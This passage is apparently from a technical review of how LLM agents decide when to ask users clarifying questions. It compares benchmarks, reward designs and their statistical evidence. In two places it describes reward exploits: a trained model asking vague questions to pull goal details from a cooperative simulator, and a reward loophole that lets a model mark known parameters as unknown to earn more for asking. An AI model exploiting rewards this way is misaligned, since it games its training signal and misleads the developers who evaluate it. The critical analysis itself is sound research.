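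Most of that agreement came from the unnecessary questions. The number of words in the questions predicted the more tiring conversation only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a weakness of penalties that grow with message length. A short question about something the user has already said gets no penalty under Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' formula and a large one under this formula.

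Zhang and colleagues also tested fixed limits with eight models in four customer-service settings, where simulated users gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per conversation and scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
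| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total points, but this overstates how much of the benefit of asking questions they kept, because they earned many of the points without asking anything. Questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 points per unit of attention, roughly half the average. A limit of three questions therefore suits users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

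The right limit on questions also depends on the model. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of attention was counted as a loss of three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

A question can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at set points during long tasks. On one set of tasks with unclear goals, agents succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time without the information and 80% of the time when they had it from the start. The rate was 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths. When it was unclear which data to use,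 the information helped until about halfway through but lowered the success rate near the end (25%, against 33% without it).

One paper concludes that any clarification after a task's midpoint is worse than none, but its results include an exception. On code repairs with a missing constraint, supplying the constraint nine-tenths of the way through raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

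A question becomes even more burdensome when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides this burden into notifying the person, answering the question and waiting for the answer. In its mathematical model, an agent can search its records for the missing fact, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with such work can be better off asking sooner because it loses less time while waiting, whereas an idle agent should often search first. In one example, adding one unit of independent work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

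They also prove that no score computed for each task separately can always put the waiting questions in the best order. Suppose agent A has an urgent question that its records will probably answer, and agent B has a less urgent one that its records probably won't. The person should answer A first. But if agent C also has a question, one that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first while A searches its records, because A will probably find its answer and leave the person free for C.

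## Does choosing questions by value improve results?

In tests by Suri and colleagues, SAGE-Agent asked far fewer questions than competing methods and made slightly better tool calls. It's less clear how much of this came from ranking the questions by value. Another group later tested SAGE-Agent on customer-service tasks, where it beat an ordinary agent but not most of the other methods.

### How ClarifyBench works

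Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of test tasks for agents that can ask questions. It has 92 tools in five domains: editing documents, controlling a car, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. On average, a task needs 3.8 tool calls and the user makes 2.4 follow-up requests.

An explicit task gives the agent everything it needs, while an ambiguous one leaves something out. An infeasible task causes an error if the agent does exactly what the user asked, for instance because a value is invalid. To make ambiguous document tasks, Suri and colleagues took tool calls that had worked for users of DocPilot, a PDF-editing assistant, and hid up to three values in each. GPT-4o wrote five requests that didn't mention the hidden values, and one person picked the best. The other four domains reuse explicit and ambiguous requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The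 infeasible tasks come from handwritten rules based on common software errors.

Suri and colleagues report 716 tasks, but their counts by type (241 explicit, 213 ambiguous and 198 infeasible) add up to 652. Of the 64 tasks without a type, 35 are document tasks.

A language model with the correct values plays the user. The main measure is coverage, the share of tool calls that have the right parameters. Suri and colleagues also report how often the agent picks the right tool, how often its parameters match the correct ones, and how many questions it asks per task.

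### Fewer questions, slightly better calls

The table compares SAGE-Agent's results on ambiguous tasks with those of four baselines, all based on ReAct. Plain ReAct has a tool for asking the user questions. ProCOT also reasons about possible ambiguities before it acts, and domain-aware ReAct gets a description of the values each parameter accepts. Active Task Disambiguation chooses questions by information gain.

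| Agent | GPT-4o: coverage | Questions | Qwen2.5-14B: coverage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain ReAct | 42.88% | 2.68 | 40.34% | 1.78 |
| ProCOT | 54.27% | 2.07 | 52.45% | 1.89 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.60% | 3.42 | 43.04% | 2.45 |
| domain-aware ReAct | 55.70% | 2.56 | 51.10% | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.73% | 1.39 | 54.56% | 1.41 |

Suri and colleagues summarise these results as SAGE-Agent achieving 7–39% higher coverage and reducing the number of questions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. The coverage gains are relative. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent's coverage was 4 percentage points higher than the best rival's and 17 points higher than plain ReAct's. The factor of 2.7 seems to come from the explicit tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, the rivals asked 1.5 to 2.5 times as many questions as SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many with Qwen.

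Results varied a lot from task to task. Each GPT-4o coverage figure in the table has a spread of 22 to 27 points, presumably the standard deviation across tasks. If so, and if we treat the agents' results as independent, the 4-point lead over domain-aware ReAct has a standard error of about 2.3 points and could be due to chance. With Qwen, the 2-point lead over ProCOT has a standard error of over 3 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, since the agents faced the same tasks. The 17-point lead over plain ReAct is much too large to be due to chance, as is the drop in the number of questions with GPT-4o.

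Most of the improvement over plain ReAct doesn't require any ranking. Domain-aware ReAct gets about 13 of the 17 points just from being given the accepted values. SAGE-Agent's clearer advantage over domain-aware ReAct is that it asks about half as many questions.

SAGE-Agent's saving in questions requires more computation. With GPT-4o, it used about 22,000 input tokens, compared with 14,000 to 18,000 for the three simpler agents. Active Task Disambiguation used about 24,000 and called the model 40 times, more than twice as often as SAGE-Agent. If these figures are per task, SAGE-Agent processes several thousand extra tokens to spare the user about one question. That is probably worthwhile because tokens are cheap, unless the extra processing keeps the user waiting.

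### What happens when nothing is missing

The explicit tasks help separate specification uncertainty from model uncertainty, because their requests are complete and missing information can't explain the agent's errors. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent had 71.67% coverage on explicit tasks, so it got about 28% of the calls wrong. On ambiguous tasks, it got about 40% wrong. If the two sets of tasks are otherwise equally hard, about 70% of its errors on ambiguous tasks would have happened even with complete requests.

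Those errors seem to come from model uncertainty. On explicit tasks, SAGE-Agent chose the right tool 94% of the time, but its parameters matched only 76% of the time. The agent that booked the wrong Friday also chose the right action but got a detail wrong.

SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per explicit task, only 0.31 fewer than per ambiguous task, so gaps in the request explain few of its questions. The rivals did worse, asking 2.10 to 2.94 questions per explicit task.

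Results on the explicit tasks also suggest that better questions are not the main reason for SAGE-Agent's higher coverage. If they were, its lead should shrink on these tasks, where there is nothing to ask about. The table shows its lead over domain-aware ReAct, which has similar information about the tools.

| Model | Ambiguous tasks | Explicit tasks | Infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
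| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.5 points | 3.7 points | 6.1 points |

SAGE-Agent's lead over domain-aware ReAct is almost the same on ambiguous and explicit tasks. The two agents differ in other ways that could help with any request. For example, SAGE-Agent writes out several candidate calls before choosing one and has a procedure for recovering from failed calls.

This comparison is rough for several reasons. The ambiguous and explicit sets contain different tasks, so one set may be harder. Some failures on explicit tasks may come from world uncertainty, such as a fare the agent should have looked up. A call may be counted as wrong even though it would have satisfied the user, and an early mistake can spoil later calls. A request labelled explicit may also contain a gap that nobody noticed.

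### Choosing questions by information gain

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) presents a method for handling ambiguous requests. It defines a request as ambiguous if some solutions meet all the stated requirements but aren't what the user wants. For example, "Write a function to search for an item in a list" doesn't specify whether the function should return the item's position or only whether the item is in the list.

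The agent first writes a sample of solutions that fit the request, along with several possible questions. It then works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one. If a share $s_k$ of the solutions leads to answer $k$, the question's information gain is

$$-\sum_k s_k\log_2 s_k.$$

The best yes/no question is therefore the one that splits the solutions most evenly. For example, if the agent is guessing an animal and has listed 20 possibilities, it prefers a question that splits them 10 to 10 over one that splits them 2 to 18.

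Kobalczyk and colleagues separate ambiguity from model uncertainty much as Suri and colleagues do. They treat ambiguity as depending on which solutions fit the request, regardless of the model used.

They tested the method on a game with 15 animals. After up to ten questions, they measured how highly the model ranked the right animal among its guesses. Choosing questions by information gain worked better than having the model write one question or write five and pick the best. The method did worse when it weighted the sampled animals by the model's probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely. This gives some support to SAGE-Agent's use of equal probabilities, because a model's probabilities may not match what a particular user wants.

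In a second test, agents wrote programs and could ask up to four questions about what the code should do. The answers came from a correct program, so they were never wrong. Choosing questions by information gain again led to more accurate code, but in both tests the advantage was smaller for more capable models. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind the best models.

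ClarifyBench doesn't show whether value is a better criterion than information gain. SAGE-Agent treats all values of an open parameter as equally likely, so a question about a parameter with $d$ values gains $\log_2 d$ bits. The question's value also rises with $d$, so the two criteria rank questions about one parameter in the same order, and SAGE-Agent would ask the same first question under either. The agents differ in how they represent the possibilities and when they stop asking. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave the stopping decision to future work, which may be why Active Task Disambiguation asked the most questions. A cleaner test would pick one of SAGE-Agent's five proposed questions at random and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Suri and colleagues don't include this comparison in their main results.

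### A test on customer-service tasks

Li and colleagues developed PROUR, the system that chooses between acting, asking and looking things up. They also rebuilt SAGE-Agent and four other methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and on the shop, airline and telecom tasks from a newer version, τ³-bench. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a τ-bench task succeeds only if the final database is exactly as expected and the agent has told the customer everything required. The table gives the average success rate across domains and the average number of steps per task.

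| Method | What it adds to the agent | τ-bench | Steps | τ³-bench | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base agent | nothing | 17.40% | 28.9 | 16.98% | 33.7 |
| SABER | asks for consent before changing anything | 20.87% | 34.4 | 23.62% | 44.0 |
| SAGE-Agent | asks about parameters, ranked by value | 21.13% | 34.5 | 23.95% | 37.3 |
| VerifiAgent | checks its work with tools | 22.57% | 43.0 | 27.23% | 30.8 |
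| IG-clarifier | asks questions, trained on information gain | 22.85% | 23.6 | 24.27% | 30.8 |
| Ask-before-Plan | predicts what to ask before planning | 23.60% | 23.5 | 26.17% | 36.5 |
| PROUR | asks the user or looks things up | 28.17% | 21.3 | 29.00% | 29.3 |

SAGE-Agent improved on the base agent by about 4 points on τ-bench and 7 on τ³-bench. The τ-bench gain came mostly from the airline tasks, where it was 6 points, or three of the 50. On the retail tasks it was 1.5 points, or fewer than two of the 115. SAGE-Agent also took more steps than the base agent, whereas Ask-before-Plan took fewer and succeeded more often.

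One reason is that SAGE-Agent's questions go to the user, while most of the missing facts in these tasks are in the database. The ranking can make this worse because it favours free-text parameters. SAGE-Agent would ask for a booking number before asking about the cabin, even though the customer may not know the number and the agent could find it in the customer's profile.

ClarifyBench doesn't reveal this weakness because its simulated user has the correct tool call, and so can even tell SAGE-Agent how much a flight costs. In effect, the benchmark turns some world uncertainty into specification uncertainty, which favors an agent that can resolve uncertainty only by asking the user.

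Still, the share of missing facts that only the user has is a poor guide to how much asking helps. Li and colleagues tested one version of PROUR that could ask but not look things up, and another that could look things up but not ask. On τ-bench, the version that asked did better (25.15% against 22.85%), even though the user had the missing information in only about 11% of steps. A wrong guess about what the customer wants probably makes the whole task fail, while the agent gets many chances to look up a fact. On τ³-bench, the version that looked things up did slightly better (26.27% against 24.83%).

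The test may be unfair to SAGE-Agent. Li and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods themselves, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at writing the candidate calls that SAGE-Agent depends on. PROUR also used a question-writing model trained on 500 shop conversations. When Qwen3-8B wrote the questions without that training, PROUR's success rate fell to 24.05%, only 3 percentage points above SAGE-Agent's and about the same as Ask-before-Plan's.

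Li and colleagues ran PROUR, but not SAGE-Agent, with stronger models. PROUR raised the success rate by 11 points for Qwen3-8B, 15 for Qwen3-32B and 11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already succeeded 37% of the time without it. So the benefit of getting missing information from the right place did not shrink as the agent improved, at least up to that level. None of these models is among the strongest available.

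### Do current agents ask without being told to?

The best evidence on current models comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine of them as agents that operate a web browser. Half of the 74 tasks were about finding information, and half were about actions such as booking a stay or sending an email. A simulated user with a detailed profile, for example a retired person with a modest income, rewrote each task in their own words and often left things out. The agent saw only this request, but it could ask up to five questions. The table gives the share of these requests on which each agent asked at least one question, and the share of its questions that were about something the user had left out.

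| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Questions in total | About a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
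| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Most of the gaps were in information tasks, where seven of the nine models asked questions on fewer than 5% of requests. On action tasks, the models mostly used questions to get confirmation from users who had said they wanted to review something first. Overall, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a missing detail. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the task's requirements. Current agents could therefore choose much better questions.

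Simply asking more questions didn't help. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the rewritten requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the five tasks where the agent went from passing to failing, the simulated user had answered its question with a condition that wasn't in the instructions, and the agent followed it.

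Better questions would also fix only part of the problem. The nine models averaged 0.689 on the original instructions and 0.441 on the rewritten requests. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got at least one requirement wrong. In only 17.1%, the agent lost points solely on things the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, and the automatic check counted this as a failure. As in ClarifyBench, most failures happened after the agent had the information.

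Software projects show a similar pattern. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models incomplete client requests from 100 paid jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents had to question a simulated client, then build the software without further help. In a separate run, the researchers quizzed each agent on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra had the best quiz score, 87.5%, but its software passed all the tests in only 67 of the 100 jobs. Models with higher quiz scores tended to deliver working software more often (correlation 0.89), but this may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

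Asking has diminishing returns in programming too. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting work, and their performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions.

### What simulated users can show

Language models played the users in all of these experiments, and they don't behave much like people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

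These habits can bias a test of clarifying questions in either direction. If a simulated user volunteers details that a person would leave out, the agent has less need to ask, so the test understates the value of good questions. ClarifyBench probably overstates it, because its simulated user always has the right answer. In *PersonaCUABench*, by contrast, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Agents averaged 0.14 in runs with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in other runs. The results of the forced-question experiment therefore depend partly on the simulator, and a person who knew what they wanted might have given GPT-6 Astra more useful answers.

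The automatic scoring is another weak point. Zhou and colleagues found that 71% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successes according to the people who judged them, and 33% of those it scored as successes were failures or only partly successful. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two methods on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence of which one customers would prefer.

Simulators are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply under identical conditions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of the same tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For SAGE-Agent, that smaller set should include people who are still undecided or who don't know a value the agent asks for.

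## Can models be trained to ask valuable questions?

An agent that calculates the value of each question has to repeat the calculation for every request. The alternative is to train a model beforehand to ask good questions without it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, so the result depends on whether valuable questions receive higher rewards than useless ones.

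### A reward weighted by certainty

Suri and colleagues turned SAGE-Agent's completeness score into a reward. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on about 9,000 examples from a dataset introduced in *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025). The accompanying test measures whether a model correctly chooses between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and reporting that its tools can't help.

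A response earns up to 1.5 points for its format, up to 1 for matching the reference tool call and up to 2 for being the right kind of action. Suri and colleagues then multiply by a certainty weight:

$$\text{Cert}=\begin{cases}\pi & \text{for a tool call}\\ 1-\pi & \text{for a question}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the product over parameters that SAGE-Agent uses (1 for a filled parameter, $1/|D_j|$ for an open one). A question therefore earns more if the call it is meant to complete has more gaps, and a call earns more if it has fewer. In the main text, the weight multiplies the whole reward, but in the appendix it multiplies only the points for the kind of action.

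The table shows accuracy on When2Call for three ways of scoring answers. With direct prompting, the model writes its own response. With multiple choice, it picks from a list. With log-probability, its answer is the listed option to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Scoring | No training | Plain reward | Certainty-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | direct prompting | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
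| 3B | multiple choice | 39.5% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| 3B | log-probability | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B | direct prompting | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| 7B | multiple choice | 39.7% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| 7B | log-probability | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The paper's abstract compares the weighted reward (last column) with no training, which gives a gain of 28.7 points for the 3B model and 26.2 for the 7B model. Comparing it with the plain reward is a better test of the weighting, and gives gains of 10.2 and 17.8 points. With multiple choice, these gains shrink to 4.7 and 1.3 points. By log-probability, the weighted reward did 2 to 2.5 points worse than the plain reward and barely better than no training.

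Suri and colleagues conclude from the direct-prompting results that the models learned to recognise when they need clarification. But a model that had learned this should also assign a higher probability to the right answer when shown the options. The training may partly have taught the models how to write their responses, since direct prompting is the closest of the three tests to their training.

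The paper reports the best of three training runs for each setting. Results probably vary a lot between runs, since the plain reward left the larger model 10 points behind the smaller one. According to the 2026 abstract, the weighting also makes training more sample-efficient, meaning it needs fewer examples. The accuracies come from one pass through the data, so they show that the models learned more from the same examples with the weighting, under one kind of test.

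### What an invented value earns

A filled parameter counts as certain, as in SAGE-Agent, so a call with an invented value gets the full weight of 1. Whether this matters depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a traveller hasn't named a London airport, nothing else is missing, and the reference response is a question. The table assumes perfect formatting.

| Response | Plain reward | Weight on the kind of action only | Weight on everything |
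|---|---|---|---|
| asks which airport | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| books Heathrow | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Booking Heathrow earns nothing for the kind of action or the tool call, so its full certainty multiplies a zero. The correctness terms do offset the invented value here. But the weighting narrows the gap between asking and guessing from 2.5 points to 1.5 or 0.5, because a question about a choice of two gets a weight of only 1/2. (The training method usually rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so the narrower gap matters mainly when the responses also differ in other ways, such as format.)

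The correctness terms help much less when the reference response is a tool call. If the traveller wants Gatwick on the last Friday in January, the right call earns 4.5 points. A call with the wrong date earns 4.25 under all three versions, because a wrong parameter loses only a quarter of a point and the certainty is 1 for both calls. The weighting therefore doesn't address model uncertainty.

The reward also has a loophole, because the program calculates the certainty from a candidate call that the model writes to go with its question. The formula doesn't check this call against what the traveller said, so the model can raise the weight on its question from 1/2 to almost 1 by marking the passenger's name as unknown as well as the airport, even if the traveller gave the name.

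### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Suri and colleagues' reward never looks at the user's reply. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng and colleagues base the reward on it. They leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, which can ask the user one question after each of the agent's tool calls or stay silent. Its reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)\Big],$$

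where $G^*$ is a written description of what the user really wants, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and the answer. The model in training also supplies the probabilities $P$. If they are accurate, the average reward over many users is the question's information gain divided by the length of the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey leather pair lowers the average log-probability of the goal from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wants to pay raises it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. The reply includes the card's number, which is hard to guess and probably takes up many tokens of the goal. A reward averaged over tokens may therefore favour questions with long, unpredictable answers,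 much as SAGE-Agent's ranking favours free text.

The reward does not penalize taking up the user's time. Not asking scores 0, so asking scores higher whenever the answer makes the goal at all more probable. Useless questions tend to score slightly below 0 because they add distracting text. These negative scores were enough to cut the number of questions per task from 4.2 before training to 1.3 after.

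In an early version, the simulated user revealed the next part of the goal in response to vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", so the model learned to ask little else. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter simulator that answers vague questions with "No, that's all", and kept the cooperative one for testing.

The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents on τ-bench by 3.7 points while adding only 0.3 steps per task. The weakest part of the evidence is a test of the reward formula, which subtracts the starting probability of the goal from the final one. Without the subtraction, success with a Qwen3-8B agent fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. But the training compares responses to the same conversation, which all have the same starting probability, so the subtraction shouldn't change which response is best. The drop may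 come from chance or from a difference in how the two versions scored silence.

This agent also had little to gain from clarification. It succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification and on 18.0% when the user explained everything in the first message, so most of its failures were not due to missing information.

Li and colleagues extend this reward to look-ups in PROUR. The method still rewards a question to the user by how much more probable the answer makes the user's true goal, and it rewards a look-up by how much more probable the result makes the next tool call in a reference solution. For example, a look-up that confirms the date of the last Friday in January would earn a reward because it makes the right search more probable. One small model learns to write both kinds of query. However, the reference solution may not be the only good one, so a look-up that supports a different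 valid route could score badly.

### A fixed judge and a bonus for asking at the right time

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which trains a model to answer questions about documents and general knowledge. Its reward has three parts. The first is the quality of the final answer. The second is 0.3 times the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer after the user replies, limited to between −0.5 and 2. The third depends only on whether the model asked.

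| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The penalty for asking about a clear question is the only part of the reward that really accounts for the user's time, and it is the same for one question as for three. Each of the reward's three parts seems to have a separate effect. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, the 7B model trained with all three parts scored 0.795 out of 1 for answer quality and asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous questions. Without the bonus, it scored 0.736 and asked about only 17.1% of them. Without the information term, it still asked about 76.3%, but scored 0.744.

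The model also asked for clarification on 26.0% of the clear questions. Only 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the conversations in which the model asked for clarification didn't need it.

CIGAsk calculates the probabilities with a fixed copy of the model, whereas Deng and colleagues, like PROUR, use the model being trained. Deng and colleagues argue that the reward should reflect the model's own belief. When Li, Wu and Meng tried using the model being trained, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, below the 0.683 they got without either the information term or the bonus. They ran training only once per setting. They also chose the size of the bonus using the same test questions as the main results, and the score was about 0.70 with a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5, so 0.795 may be partly due to luck.

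### Comparing asking with carrying on

Information gain can favour questions that hardly improve the outcome, as in the example of the aisle and window seats. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead judges a question by its effect on the outcome.

CLEAT starts from one point in a conversation with one hidden goal, then runs the agent several times after asking the question and several times without it. The difference in average results is the question's residual value:

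$$g(h,z)=Q(h,z)-V(h),$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is the information to ask for, $Q$ is the expected result if the agent asks for it, and $V$ is the expected result if it carries on as it normally would. It may still ask questions of its own when it carries on. If the agent would have asked about the airport anyway, making it ask has little value.

The residual value of a question is close to its value in decision theory, but it is measured for the agent as it is instead of an ideal one. A real agent can misunderstand the answer, so the residual value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty. The value also changes as the agent learns to use answers better or to do the task without them, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it during training.

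The penalty for asking is subtracted from the result, and is zero if a test sets none. A small additional network learns from the measured values to predict the value of each possible question. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The agent itself learns from the results of the runs, not from the network's predictions.

Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 other methods on ten sets of tasks, using Qwen3-4B for every method. CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten sets, six of which are shown in the table. The "value rule" is their simplified version of Dong and colleagues' method, in which an untrained model predicts its chances of success with and without asking.

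| Tasks | No training | Value rule at time of use | Deng and colleagues' reward | Reward for results only | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| travel preferences | 26.7 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 63.7 |
| guessing a hidden target | 49.1 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| recognising incomplete requests | 65.7 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 84.0 |
| airline service | 23.8 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 35.0 |
| shop service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
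| telecom service | 20.0 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 24.9 |

The leads on travel preferences and incomplete requests are large, but on telecom service CLEAT leads a simple reward for results by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain instead of residual value to choose which questions to explore during training. This scored lower in all six settings they tested, and in two it scored worse than no guidance.

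### Two questions under each reward

The table compares the average rewards for each question in the earlier example, where the traveller hasn't named an airport or a seat. The agent gives Heathrow a probability of 0.9, and aisle and window seats are equally likely. The wrong airport costs £100, the wrong seat £2 and a question £3. The table leaves out the parts of the reward that are the same for any well-formed response. For CIGAsk, it assumes that the training data labels the request as ambiguous and that the correct answer is the full booking.

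| Reward | "Heathrow or Gatwick?" | "Aisle or window?" | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainty-weighted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 × (1 − 1/4) for either question |
| Deng and colleagues, PROUR | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | before dividing by the length of the goal |
| CIGAsk | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.3 for asking, plus 0.3 × the limited gain |
| CLEAT, results in pounds | 7 | −2 | saving minus £3 |
| CLEAT, match reward | 0.05 | 0.45 | rise in the chance of an exact match |

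The certainty-weighted reward gives the questions the same score because it depends on the gaps in the call, not on which gap the question is about. The information-based rewards favour the seat question. CLEAT favours the airport question, but only if the results reflect how serious a mistake is. With the match reward, which is closer to how most tests score agents, CLEAT also favours the seat question.

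### Training or calculating at the time of use

Training takes a lot of computation once, while calculating the value of questions adds computation to every request. Training the 7B version of CIGAsk takes about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Training CLEAT takes two of these processors and, at the settings that Huang and colleagues describe, up to about 10,000 simulated runs. Once trained, CIGAsk writes its question directly, whereas SAGE-Agent processes thousands of extra tokens per task. Training doesn't always remove the extra computation at the time of use, since PROUR has a trained question writer and still makes 30 model calls per step.

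A developer who can't retrain a model can also attach a small model trained to write questions. Deng and colleagues' small model helped all five agents they attached it to. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an untrained Qwen3-8B helped just as much, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained model.

Calculating a question's value adapts more easily to new tools than training a model does. SAGE-Agent needs only a new tool's parameters and domains, while a trained model has to generalise from the tools it practised with. Some evidence suggests that trained models can do this. PROUR's question writer trained only on shop conversations. Compared with the same model without training, it raised success by almost 9 points on airline tasks and by under 3 points on shop tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the gain there amounts to about four tasks. CLEAT also did best on two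 kinds of task it hadn't trained on. Li, Wu and Meng retrained CIGAsk for each of its three main tests.

The cost of a mistake can also change. If an airline raises its ticket-change fee from £5 to £50, a developer can update one number in a calculation like that of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, but a model that learned to guess because mistakes cost little may need retraining.

All the trained methods require the right answer during training. Deng and colleagues' method requires the user's true goal, PROUR requires the goal and a reference solution, and CIGAsk requires the correct answer and a label for whether the question is ambiguous. Suri and colleagues' method requires only a reference response. CLEAT also has to return to the same point in a conversation several times with the same user, which is easy with a simulator and almost impossible with a person. Calculation requires none of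 this, but it cannot correct a belief that is wrong from the start.

The trained methods depend on the quality of their simulated users. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with Qwen2.5-7B, CIGAsk's score hardly changed (0.783 against 0.795), but with Qwen2.5-3B it fell to 0.677. The 3B simulator's reply matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of the eight conversations checked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system also simulates replies, but a bad reply affects only one decision, whereas a model can learn a bad habit from bad replies during training.

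Training can use real results instead of a model's predictions, which tended to be too optimistic in Dong and colleagues' method. But real results are noisy. CLEAT usually compares two runs that ask its preferred question with two that don't. If each run succeeds about 30% of the time, the measured difference has a standard error of about 46 percentage points, far larger than the value of a typical question. The network that predicts values has to average out this noise over many conversations.

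CLEAT combines the two approaches by training the agent and also predicting the value of each question at the time of use. Without those predictions, the trained agent scored between 0.4 and 6.1 points lower in six settings. On travel preferences, it still scored 59.5 without them, 9 points above the best competing method.
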